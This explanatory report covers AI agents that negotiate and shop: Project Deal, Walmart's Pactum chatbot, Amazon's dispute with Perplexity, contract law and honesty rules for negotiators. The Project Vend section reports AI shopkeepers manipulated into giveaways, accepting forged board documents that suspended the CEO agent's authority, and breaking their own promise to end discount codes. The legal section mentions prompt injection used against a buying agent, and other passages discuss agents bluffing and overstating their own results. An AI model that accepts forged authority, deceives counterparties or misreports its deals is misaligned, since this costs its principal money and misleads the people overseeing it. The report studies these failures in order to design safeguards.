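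Specific permissions can also have a large effect. One participant told her agent it could buy itself one gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Without that permission, even a better model or a tougher bargainer probably wouldn't have bought them.

The effect of asking prices is less certain. Sellers who asked for more sold their items for more, but owners of better items also ask for more. If higher asking prices do raise sale prices, the asking price would be one of the most valuable lines in a seller's mandate. A high price can also leave an item unsold. A seller could test this by starting high and telling the agent when to lower the price, for example "ask $90 until Thursday, then $75".

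So developers shouldn't treat these results as a reason to ignore the mandate. The setup screen should probably give less room to a slider from "friendly" to "ruthless" than to questions about limits, opening prices, purpose and existing belongings. Developers who include the slider should tell users that Anthropic's experiments found little benefit from the ruthless end.

### Why hardly anyone noticed

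In Project Deal's mixed runs, 28 people who ranked their results had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Opus users were also 0.217 points more satisfied with individual deals on a seven-point scale, but Anthropic found neither difference statistically significant.

Twenty-eight people are too few to settle the question. Even if 61% of all users preferred Opus's results, as in this group, a test of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six. People may therefore notice a better agent somewhat more often than the experiment could establish.

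Participants could reasonably prefer the Haiku run because they were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales. Someone whose Haiku agent overpaid by $3 for a novel she loved may be happier than she would be with a cheap one she would never open.

On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 means fair to both, people gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents an average of 4.06. However, they could only judge the deal in front of them. A seller who gets $38 for a broken folding bicycle has no reason to feel cheated unless she knows that another agent could have got $65.

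The survey showed participants their results from all four runs, which gave them an advantage over real customers, who see only one result. Eight of the 69 participants never started the survey and nine more didn't finish it, so the most dissatisfied people could be missing from the responses.

Experience won't help a typical user much in noticing that her agent overpays. Suppose the prices of comparable used items have a standard deviation of $10, and her agent overpays by $2.50 each time. The error in her average shrinks with the square root of the number of purchases, and she can tell the overpayment from bad luck only when it is about twice that error. That takes (2 × 10 / 2.5)², or 64, purchases. If she buys ten second-hand items a year, she'll need more than six years to be fairly sure, and by then her agent will run on a different model.

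Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend on their quality and on how users weigh good decisions against saving effort. If users can't see the quality of a decision, they can only judge an agent by the effort it saves them. They may favour an agent that asks few questions and closes deals quickly, even though asking more questions is the most likely way to fix the failures in Project Swap. A developer could also move its free users to a cheaper model and receive few complaints.

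Colliander cites Vaccaro, who warns that gaps in bargaining power may grow if strong models mostly go to those with the most resources, even though the models could also give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. People on the losing side would have trouble objecting to a disadvantage they couldn't see.

### What an agent should report

The agent should keep a complete transcript for disputes, but few shoppers will read 30 messages about a $65 bicycle. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents.

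She might read this:

> We bought the bicycle for $65. Your limit was $80. The last five similar bicycles sold for $48–$70, with a median of $58. The seller asked for $75 and we opened at $55. Of the two other sellers, one had the wrong frame size and one did not reply. We told the seller that you need it by Saturday. We did not check the brakes.

The $58 is the most important figure here because it shows the buyer that she may have overpaid by $7, perhaps because of the remark about Saturday. She can then ask the agent to keep her deadline private next time. Without the $58, the $65 price would look like a saving of $15 against the limit or $10 against the asking price.

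A discount from the asking price is a poor substitute because the seller sets the asking price. Suppose one seller asks $20 for an item and accepts $18, a discount of 10%. Another asks $46 for the same item and accepts $24. The second buyer's agent could report a discount of 48%, although its principal paid $6 more. These differences are about the same as those in Project Deal, where aggressive sellers asked $26 more than the others and sold for $6 more.

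The agent's report also needs to cover deals that didn't happen. Haiku users in Project Deal missed about two deals each, and a missed deal is even harder to notice than a bad price. If the agent writes only "no suitable bicycle found", its principal can't tell whether the market was empty or the agent gave up too soon. The agent should list the best offer it refused and explain why.

Ordinary code should fill in the report's prices, limits and number of sellers from the records, because otherwise the model that negotiated would be assessing its own performance. For example, a report that repeated the cowboy agent's claim to be meeting in the middle at $55 would mislead the person paying. A second model could search the transcript for disclosures and unchecked claims, although it may miss some hints.

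For rare goods, the software may find no comparable sales. It should then report this and leave the price ungraded, since a confident estimate based on two bad matches would be worse than no estimate. Listings show only asking prices, so the marketplace can help by giving every agent access to completed sale prices, with the buyers' and sellers' names removed.

Some of this information is more useful before payment. A two-line preview ("Snowboard, $70, same model as the one you own") would have kept the participant from buying a duplicate, if the agent had a record of the first one. Without that record, the name and a photograph would have been enough for him to object. For small purchases, previewing each one would take more attention than it saves. A monthly summary could compare the total spent with the total for similar items, which would also make a repeated overpayment of $2.50 easier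 to spot.

No single user can compare agents on a large scale, so the developer should. It could randomly assign two versions of its agent to thousands of consenting users, measure the prices each version gets for similar goods, and publish the difference. Satisfaction scores can't replace this test. In Project Deal, the developer would have had almost no way to tell from them that half of the people in the mixed markets had a weaker agent. The developer should also name the model in each report and tell users when the model changes.

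## What deployed systems have shown so far

Large firms began using automated negotiators for real transactions before consumers did. In 2019, Walmart licensed a chatbot from Pactum that negotiates contracts for large corporations.

### Pactum and Walmart's smaller suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than better terms were worth. A 1.5% saving on a $20,000 contract is $300, and paying a buyer for a day of emails could cost that much.

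The chatbot takes over those emails and negotiates with a person at the supplier, but the firm makes the main decisions before the chatbot sends the first one. Pactum's *Capture savings* explains that customers set the rules and thresholds in advance, with different limits for each region or category if they want, and that anything outside the limits goes to their staff. The chatbot therefore has a mandate with a hard limit and a check-back. It can run thousands of negotiations at once, translate them, and go back to suppliers who declined or never answered.

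Suppose a chain of bicycle shops used such a system to negotiate with a bell maker. The chain might authorise the chatbot to offer payment within 15 days for a 2% discount, or within 45 days at the current price. The bell maker's choice would show whether she cares more about price or early payment, and neither side would have to state a limit.

Walmart's Canadian business began piloting a chatbot to negotiate with suppliers in January 2021. DeWitt, the Walmart manager who revived the project after the pandemic delayed it, co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article. DeWitt and the co-authors report that the chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. It then introduced the system in three other countries.

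These figures measure the results against Walmart's target and the old contracts. The old contracts are a fair baseline if the alternative was not to negotiate, but some prices might have changed anyway. If the 1.5% covers only the suppliers who agreed, the saving across all the suppliers the chatbot approached was just under 1%, before Pactum's fee.

Longer payment terms can also look better than they are. If the bicycle chain pays a $10,000 bill 20 days later and can borrow at 6% a year, the delay is worth $33 to it. If the bell maker has to borrow at 15%, the same delay costs her $82. Both would be better off if the chain paid on the original date and got $50 off. An agent rewarded for every extra day will miss that deal, so a firm should convert all the terms into money before telling the agent what to pursue.

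Firms differ in how much they let the software agree to without human approval. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, though a supplier's staff might also learn how the system concedes.

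Vendors' figures usually leave out what would have happened without the software. Pactum suggests a pilot of around 150 negotiations, and a customer could use half of the suppliers as a comparison group. But if price changes vary between suppliers with a standard deviation of 5%, two groups of 75 would measure the saving only to within about 1.6 percentage points. That margin is larger than the 1.5% saving Walmart reported. A firm would need several hundred suppliers in each group to be reasonably sure of an effect that small. It should also follow the contracts to their next renewal, in case suppliers who gave a discount then raise their prices.

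Consumers are unlikely to get similar results. A small supplier has a strong reason to keep Walmart as a customer, but the seller of a second-hand bicycle will probably never hear from the buyer again.

### Agents for ordinary buyers and sellers

Consumers' agents have a much shorter track record. *FishBargain* (2025) presents an agent for sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. The paper reports that language models bargained poorly by themselves, because haggling requires taking the initiative and handling numbers.

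One design divides the work into three parts. When a buyer writes "Would you take $55 if I collect it today?", a price extractor picks out the $55, a policy planner chooses the next move, and an utterance generator writes the reply. A developer can conveniently add a price check between the planner's decision and the reply.

*FishBargain* says that the project has just started and that the agent lets sellers with little time or skill make more deals. But a seller can still end up worse off if the agent gets those extra deals by cutting prices too far.

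*Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test of AI seller agents, with 3,014 tasks and 9,892 products. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba. The test scores each turn on whether the agent has understood what the buyer wants, rather than relying only on the final price. For example, an agent that forgets a buyer's offer to collect a bicycle may quote her a delivery charge and lose the sale. But a high score doesn't show how much money a real seller would gain.

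Cars offer larger savings, because dealers already haggle and a 2% discount on a $30,000 car is $600. CarEdge, an American car-buying company, sells an AI agent that contacts dealers for its customers. Such a service should measure its savings against what other customers pay for the same car, since a discount from the list price can look large even when the agent did little. The buyer's price limit also has to cover fees such as a "preparation charge".

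Companies have published a few results from agents that negotiate bills or make bookings. In 2022 the American company DoNotPay showed its bot haggling with Comcast's support chat and getting $120 a year off an internet bill. The vendor chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the bot failed. Google gave The New York Times more useful figures in 2019 for Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables. People made about a quarter of the calls from the start and stepped into about 15% of the rest, so roughly 36% of calls involved a person on Google's side. Today's models need less help, but vendors should still report this share, because customers may think they're paying for software when call-centre staff handle the difficult cases.

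### Which shops let agents in

A shopping agent first needs access to the online shop. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) compared several retailers' policies. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) adds Shopify, which provides the software behind many online shops.

| Retailer or platform | Policy towards outside agents, autumn 2026 |
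|---|---|
| QVC | Agents can complete purchases |
| Shopify | Welcomes Muse, Meta's assistant |
| Walmart | Shoppers can choose products in Google's Gemini, but Walmart's own agent, Sparky, then takes over the basket |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents while it builds its own |

Retailers were divided in much the same way in November, when Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) named Amazon among the shops that refuse agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well. Some refusals are accidental, because sites can mistake a shopping agent for a scraper, a program that copies their content in bulk (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*).

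Amazon's policy matters most because of its size. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases still closed on Amazon's own website.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and Meta

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (October 2025), written on Amazon's behalf, accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued a few days later.

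Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that Comet gives customers a much worse shopping experience. Retail Dive quotes the company's complaint that outside agents often show wrong prices and delivery dates. Amazon still expects to find ways to work with them.

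Perplexity replied that Amazon cares more about "serving you ads, sponsored results" and steering purchases with upsells and confusing offers (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity also sees the lawsuit as an attempt to suppress a competing AI product, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

A shop has good reason to want to know who placed an order, because it has to deal with the return if an agent orders the wrong bicycle. But a shop that can identify an agent can also block it or charge it more. Amazon also has a financial motive. Goswami points out that retailers like Amazon sell shoppers' attention to advertisers and pitch them extra products. In Besbes and colleagues' tests, a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, which suggests that advertising to agents may be worth little.

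In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then cancelled it on August 4. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, which applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. When someone uses Perplexity's Comet assistant, their own browser loads the Amazon page, and the assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The appeals judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

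The ruling is narrow because it depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly. An agent that shops from its developer's own servers might be treated differently. Ropes & Gray also points out that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a private contract.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (summarised in MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10. In its August opinion, it had written that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

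Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Perplexity has won on the hacking claim for now, but the lawsuit continues.

Amazon blocked Muse the evening before the new filing, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block and lists security, privacy and transparency among Amazon's reasons. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

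Muse's users see a notice on Amazon that they have agreed to the store's conditions. If an agent gets around a block, the customer could therefore be the one who breaks the contract, and might lose her account. Developers should make their agents identify themselves and stop when a store refuses them, unless the user understands and accepts that risk.

### What a refusal costs the buyer

An agent can use a shop's price as an outside option only if it can see the price and the buyer can get the goods there. If the repair shop blocks the bicycle buyer's agent and the next cheapest bicycle costs $95, the agent's outside option rises from $80 to $95. If the two sides then split the difference, the price they agree on rises from $65 to $72.50.

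The buyer can still look up the shop's price herself and add it to the mandate, which restores the $80 limit. Before it starts to bargain, the agent should therefore list the shops that turned it away, so that she can check the important ones. If she doesn't, the agent can't honestly tell the seller that she can get the bicycle elsewhere for $80.

Blocking raises the buyer's expected total most when the cheapest shops do it. In the search example, prices are spread evenly between $80 and $120, each attempt costs the agent $0.50, and the buyer expects to spend $86.32 in total. If half the shops refuse the agent at random, each usable quote costs $1 on average and her expected total rises by only $2.62. But if every shop with a price below $90 refuses it, her expected total rises by $10, even though only a quarter of the shops are blocking.

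An agent that can see a price but can't pay can truthfully mention the offer, but the buyer has to complete the purchase herself, so the agent should check with her before it turns down the private seller. If the shop allows only its own agent, she can use that agent to look up the price without telling it her limit.

### Shopkeepers that people talked into losses

Selling agents have had more trouble with persistent customers. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on Slack.

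Anthropic reports that employees talked the AI shopkeeper into giving them discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. It also priced metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers got the 25% employee discount, it agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An agent's promise in one conversation evidently doesn't bind its later behavior as a rule would.

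The shopkeeper also missed good deals. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It needed an instruction to accept profitable offers, because a minimum price alone would not have led it to take the deal.

For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools. For example, it could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Anthropic considers required procedures like this among the most effective changes, and weeks with negative margins largely disappeared.

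A second agent, the "CEO", was less useful. It set sales targets, and financial decisions required its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

If a shop gives away $100 a week in discounts and $20 in refunds, cutting discounts by 80% would save $80. But if refunds tripled as a result, the shop would save only $40 overall. A seller's minimum price should therefore apply to what the seller keeps after refunds, credits and free extras. Anthropic found that the CEO agent, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper agent, had many of the same blind spots, so approval from a copy of the agent is a poor substitute for approval from the principal.

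The experiment can't show how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same period. The employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Some tried other tricks, such as buying gold bars below the market price. Another employee got both agents to accept a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead. A 1958 US law prohibits such contracts, but a check on the price alone would not have caught the problem.

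Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal attack the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The journalists persuaded the shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation. By the newspaper's own account, a reporter also produced forged board documents that suspended the CEO's authority, the agents accepted them, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Earlier, at Anthropic, an employee had convinced the shopkeeper without evidence that a colleague had won a vote, and it announced him as the new CEO.

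Better judgement about documents would help, but a developer can avoid relying on it. Software can accept changes to the mandate only from the principal's logged-in account, so a forged instruction in the chat can't change what the agent is able to sell or spend. Neither phase added new safeguards of this sort, so we can't tell from their results how well such a rule would work. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training models to be helpful, and that this made the shopkeeper act like a friend who wants to be nice.

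### When the customer is also an agent

In nearly all these systems, an agent dealt with people or with a posted price. The main exception is Project Deal, whose agents traded among colleagues. Fortune notes that the negotiation expert Chris Voss, one of Rand's teachers, bases his methods on psychology, so they work as long as the other side is human. Results from Walmart's suppliers or Anthropic's staff may therefore change considerably once those people send agents too.

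A human supplier may eventually accept a small discount to stop the messages, but an agent can keep refusing at almost no cost. A customer's agent can also keep asking. Suppose a seller grants an unreasonable request once in a thousand independent attempts. A person who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of success, while an agent that tries a thousand times has about a 63% chance. The developer of a seller's agent should therefore enforce the minimum price in code and limit how often a customer can reopen the same request.

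## Rules already written in law, professions and AI companies

If no software stops an agent from agreeing to a bad price, the law decides who has to pay it. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent has a limit of $80 but accepts $95. If she wants to cancel and the seller insists on payment, he has the better case in most places.

### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

Most US states have a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the states made only minor changes and that New York has its own statute. Under the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button she knows will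 complete the sale.

Section 14 says only that a contract can exist. It leaves the terms to ordinary contract law and has no rule for an agent that exceeds its limit. If the buyer had sent a human agent with a secret limit, she would usually have to honour the purchase as long as her own conduct had led the seller to believe the agent could agree to $95. A program can't hold authority the way a person does, but a court that treats it as the buyer's tool would probably reach the same result.

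Another part of UETA lets people undo some mistakes. A shopper who types 11 bicycles instead of one into a shop's automated system can cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. This doesn't help a bicycle buyer whose own agent made the mistake.

The United Nations commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL (2025), adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but the law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not by itself excuse that person.

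To decide who "uses" a system, a court can look at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three factors point to the buyer if she brought her own agent. The case is harder if the marketplace lends her one, because the marketplace may control most of the settings.

### The $95 bicycle

Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can choose to adopt, may free the buyer from the deal. Under it, the seller can't rely on the acceptance by the buyer's agent if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The table applies this test to several versions of the case.

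| What happened | Likely result under Article 8 |
|---|---|
| The seller knew nothing about the limit | She owes $95 |
| Her agent had told him that $80 was its limit | Uncertain |
| He had seen a signed mandate with an $80 limit | She can probably refuse |
| He used prompt injection to make the agent accept | She can almost certainly refuse |
| The agent accepted $950 instead of $95 | She can probably refuse |

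In the basic case, $95 is an ordinary price for such a bicycle, so the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake. Even if the agent has mentioned the $80 limit, the seller can answer that buyers often name a limit and then go above it. Bluffing therefore weakens buyers' legal position, because a seller can reasonably ignore a true $80 limit if agents routinely call $60 their limit and then pay $70.

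Without Article 8, even an absurd price may not be enough to undo a deal. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no right to reverse automated trades that its faulty software had let through at about 250 times the market price. The majority considered what the winning side's programmer knew or believed when he wrote his program, and did not find that he knew of the other traders' mistake.

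The buyer also has to show that she couldn't reasonably have expected her agent to overspend. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the worst-performing buyer's agent exceeded its budget nearly 12% of the time. If a developer publishes a figure like that, the seller can argue that she was warned. UNCITRAL accepts that information about a system may count, but notes that it may not be decisive because users may not understand it well enough.

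Cancelling the sale is a poor remedy anyway. It would save the buyer $15, because she could go to the repair shop instead, but cost the seller $45, because his only alternative is the $50 dealer. If she has no right to cancel and refuses to pay, he could sell to the dealer and claim the $45 difference from her. She does better to keep the bicycle and seek the $15 from her agent's developer. The Model Law doesn't deal with that claim, so whether she can recover the money depends on the developer's terms and on any promise that the agent would respect her limit.

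*Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a legal technology article about Project Deal, suggests that the agent that bought a duplicate snowboard arguably exceeded its mandate. The agent's principal had never ruled out a second snowboard, though, so the purchase looks more like bad judgement within the mandate, which Article 8 would do little to address.

The same article quotes Anthropic's view that the legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". That is too strong a claim about whether contracts are valid, but a fair one about how users, developers and marketplaces should share the losses.

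### European proposals that shift the risk

Model rules from the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European legislation, would protect consumers more. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises these rules, which cover consumers' "digital assistants". Article 6 requires suppliers either to let the consumer confirm a purchase or to let her object to it, though she can opt out of both. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Other articles deal with suppliers' conflicts of interest and require a supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows to be a problem.

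Under Article 22, the bicycle buyer would have a better chance of escaping the $95 price, and the loss could fall on a seller who did nothing wrong. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some of the provisions might go too far and hold back innovation. A confirmation step avoids much of this conflict because the buyer can reject the $95 price before there is a contract.

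The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* covers deals between a consumer and a business, whichever of them is selling, so it would not apply to the sale of a bicycle between two private individuals.

A marketplace can put similar rules in its terms without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the parameters in the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably expect, or an action that departs from the user's own settings. The $95 purchase clearly meets the last definition, regardless of what the seller knew.

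One version of the draft terms lets the user accept or reject an unexpected outcome, which could give the buyer a free option. She could reject the $95 deal if she finds another bicycle for $70 the next morning, and keep it if the other bicycles are gone. The draft limits this tactic by requiring prompt notice. A marketplace can prevent it by recording her limit in advance and blocking any acceptance above it, so the $95 deal is never made.

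### Consumer and competition authorities

Authorities in the US, the UK and the EU mostly apply existing law to shopping agents. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses for unfair or deceptive practices, so a shop risks legal action if its agent falsely claims to have another buyer. The same power covers developers' advertising. DoNotPay, whose bot negotiated a Comcast bill, agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC accused it of calling its service a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. A developer that promises "the best price" should expect to need evidence too.

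Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. Under its 2026 guidance on AI agents, a business is responsible for its agent much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

EU law requires traders to disclose when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. More rules may follow. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (February 2026) forecast that the European Commission would propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026, and listed personalisation and digital contracts among the main topics of debate.

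The most useful protection for an agent's user may be the long-standing right to cancel an online purchase. In the EU and the UK, people who buy from a business online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, but the US has no general right of this kind. The buyer wouldn't have to prove what she expected from her agent. Suppose a bad purchase would otherwise cost her $40, returning it costs $10 in postage, and 6% of her agent's purchases are bad. The right to return is then worth 6% of $30, or $1.80 per purchase, and her agent should pay up to that much more to a seller who accepts returns, which private sellers usually don't have to do.

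It is less clear how consumer law protects the agent itself from deception. The test in EU law is generally whether a practice would mislead the average consumer. If a shop shows a false "Overall Pick" label only to agents, no consumer sees it, yet it may well determine what a consumer buys. Regulators could close this gap by treating a practice that misleads a consumer's agent as one that misleads the consumer.

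Competition law is clearest about explicit agreements. If sellers' agents agree on minimum prices in a private channel, the sellers can't escape liability by blaming the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a firm's pricing algorithm to an employee working under its direction. Tacit collusion is harder to challenge, because companies may generally observe their rivals' prices and respond to them independently.

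A default setting in a marketplace can also be evidence of an agreement between sellers. Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system, capped online discounts at 3% and announced the cap in a system message. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies that knew about the message and didn't object could be presumed to have colluded. A developer that caps discounts across all the shops using its agent, and tells them so, would run a similar risk.

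Sharing data between competitors creates another danger. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, partly because the software used competing landlords' private data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using such data to set current rents. A developer of selling agents should likewise keep one shop's reservation prices from its rivals' agents.

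None of this gives a consumer's agent a general right to negotiate. Zach Shefska, the head of CarEdge, told Kern (2026, *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*) that businesses shouldn't have to deal with every agent, but that a car dealer that gives human shoppers a written price should need a compelling reason to withhold it from an authorised agent. CarEdge sells such an agent, so it would benefit from that rule. Still, a dealer can check an agent's authority without withholding the price.

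### What lawyers may say

Lawyers negotiate for other people, and their rules distinguish between kinds of false statement. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt in their own versions, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to the official comment, negotiators don't ordinarily take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact.

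A lawyer for the bicycle buyer could therefore say that the buyer won't pay more than $60, even though she would pay $80. The Association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006) allows a lawyer to understate what a client is willing to pay, but not to claim that the client's board has formally rejected any higher figure when the board has approved one. An AI agent that falsely says "my mandate forbids me to go above $60" is making the same kind of claim as the lawyer who misstates the board's decision.

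Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts that help the other side. But they can't use half-truths that amount to a false statement, and they may have to disclose a fact to avoid helping a client commit fraud. So the seller's lawyer might in some cases be allowed to stay silent about a cracked frame, but could not describe the frame as sound.

The tolerance for bluffing depends on both sides knowing the convention. Two lawyers know it, but a private seller may believe that $60 is final and sell to the dealer instead. An AI agent might take the statement literally too. A lawyer who goes too far can lose the licence to practise, but an agent has nothing comparable to lose, so any penalty has to fall on its developer or user.

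Law firms also have to avoid conflicts of interest, so a firm normally can't represent both the buyer and the seller in a negotiation. AI developers, however, routinely supply the agents for both sides. Keeping the two agents' conversations separate prevents leaks between them, but the developer still chooses the default settings for both and may be tempted to favour whichever side pays it more.

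### Which decisions stay with the client

Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives and decides whether to settle, while the lawyer has more say over the means. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to report a settlement offer promptly, unless the client has already indicated that it would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to decide. The bicycle mandate has the same structure. The agent can accept prices up to $70, must ask the user about prices between $70 and $80, and must refuse anything higher.

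Two of the official comments are directly relevant to how hard an agent should push. According to the first, lawyers usually defer to the client about the expense of a tactic and about concern for other people it might hurt. Under the second, a lawyer is not bound "to press for every advantage that might be realized for a client". Lawyers can therefore show restraint and still be loyal to a client, but the client has a large say in how much restraint they show.

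This division of labour assumes that lawyer and client talk with each other. A lawyer can notice that a client has misunderstood an offer and explain it again. A user who spends five minutes setting up a shopping agent may never think about what the seller stands to lose. She may also take three hours to answer a question about a $72 bicycle, while a client with a lawsuit at stake would rarely take that long. The developer therefore has to choose sensible defaults for the questions she hasn't considered.

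### What brokers owe their customers

American stockbrokers have a duty of best execution. Under Rule 5310 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, a broker must use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer's price is as favourable as possible under prevailing conditions. Relevant factors include how many markets the broker checked, the size of the order and how easily the broker could get the quoted price. A broker can meet this duty even if the price later looks poor.

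A shopping agent could have a similar duty to check a reasonable number of sellers. Brokerage firms that don't review each order's execution have to review execution at least every quarter. This part of the rule would transfer especially well to shopping agents, because a developer can review many users' purchases together. One user needs 64 purchases to detect that her agent overpays by $2.50. A developer that examines 1,000 comparable purchases would estimate the average overpayment to within about 63 cents, which is precise enough to detect a $2.50 problem easily.

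FINRA requires written authorisation before a broker can use discretion in a customer's account. An exception applies when the customer chooses the security and the amount and leaves only the price and timing to the broker, but that permission normally expires at the end of the day. A buyer could set similar limits for her agent. It could decide when to buy a particular bicycle and what to pay, but only until the end of the day, and it would need broader permission to choose a different bicycle.

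The comparison works best for identical goods from several shops, because shares of the same company are interchangeable. A second-hand bicycle may be cheaper because its brakes are worse. Brokers also mostly look for a good price in an existing market and don't have to persuade a reluctant seller. Best execution therefore supports a duty to search and compare, but gives little guidance on bluffing or disclosure.

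### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. Claude should also "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", including through white lies and misleading but technically true statements. Claude may still decline to reveal information.

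This makes the constitution stricter than the lawyers' rule. The table shows how each would probably apply when the buyer's real limit is $80 and she has no other offer.

| Statement by the buyer's agent | A lawyer under Rule 4.1 | Claude under its constitution |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather not discuss her limit" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "She won't pay more than $60" | Usually allowed | Probably forbidden |
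| "Her mandate forbids me to pay more than $60" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Another seller has offered $55" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, focuses more on the user. In its 2025 versions, the main rule against lying concerns misleading the user, and no comparable passage covers the other party in a negotiation. Its general rules against illegal activity and harm to others would rule out fraud, but it is less clear whether they allow an agent to call $60 its final offer when it would pay more.

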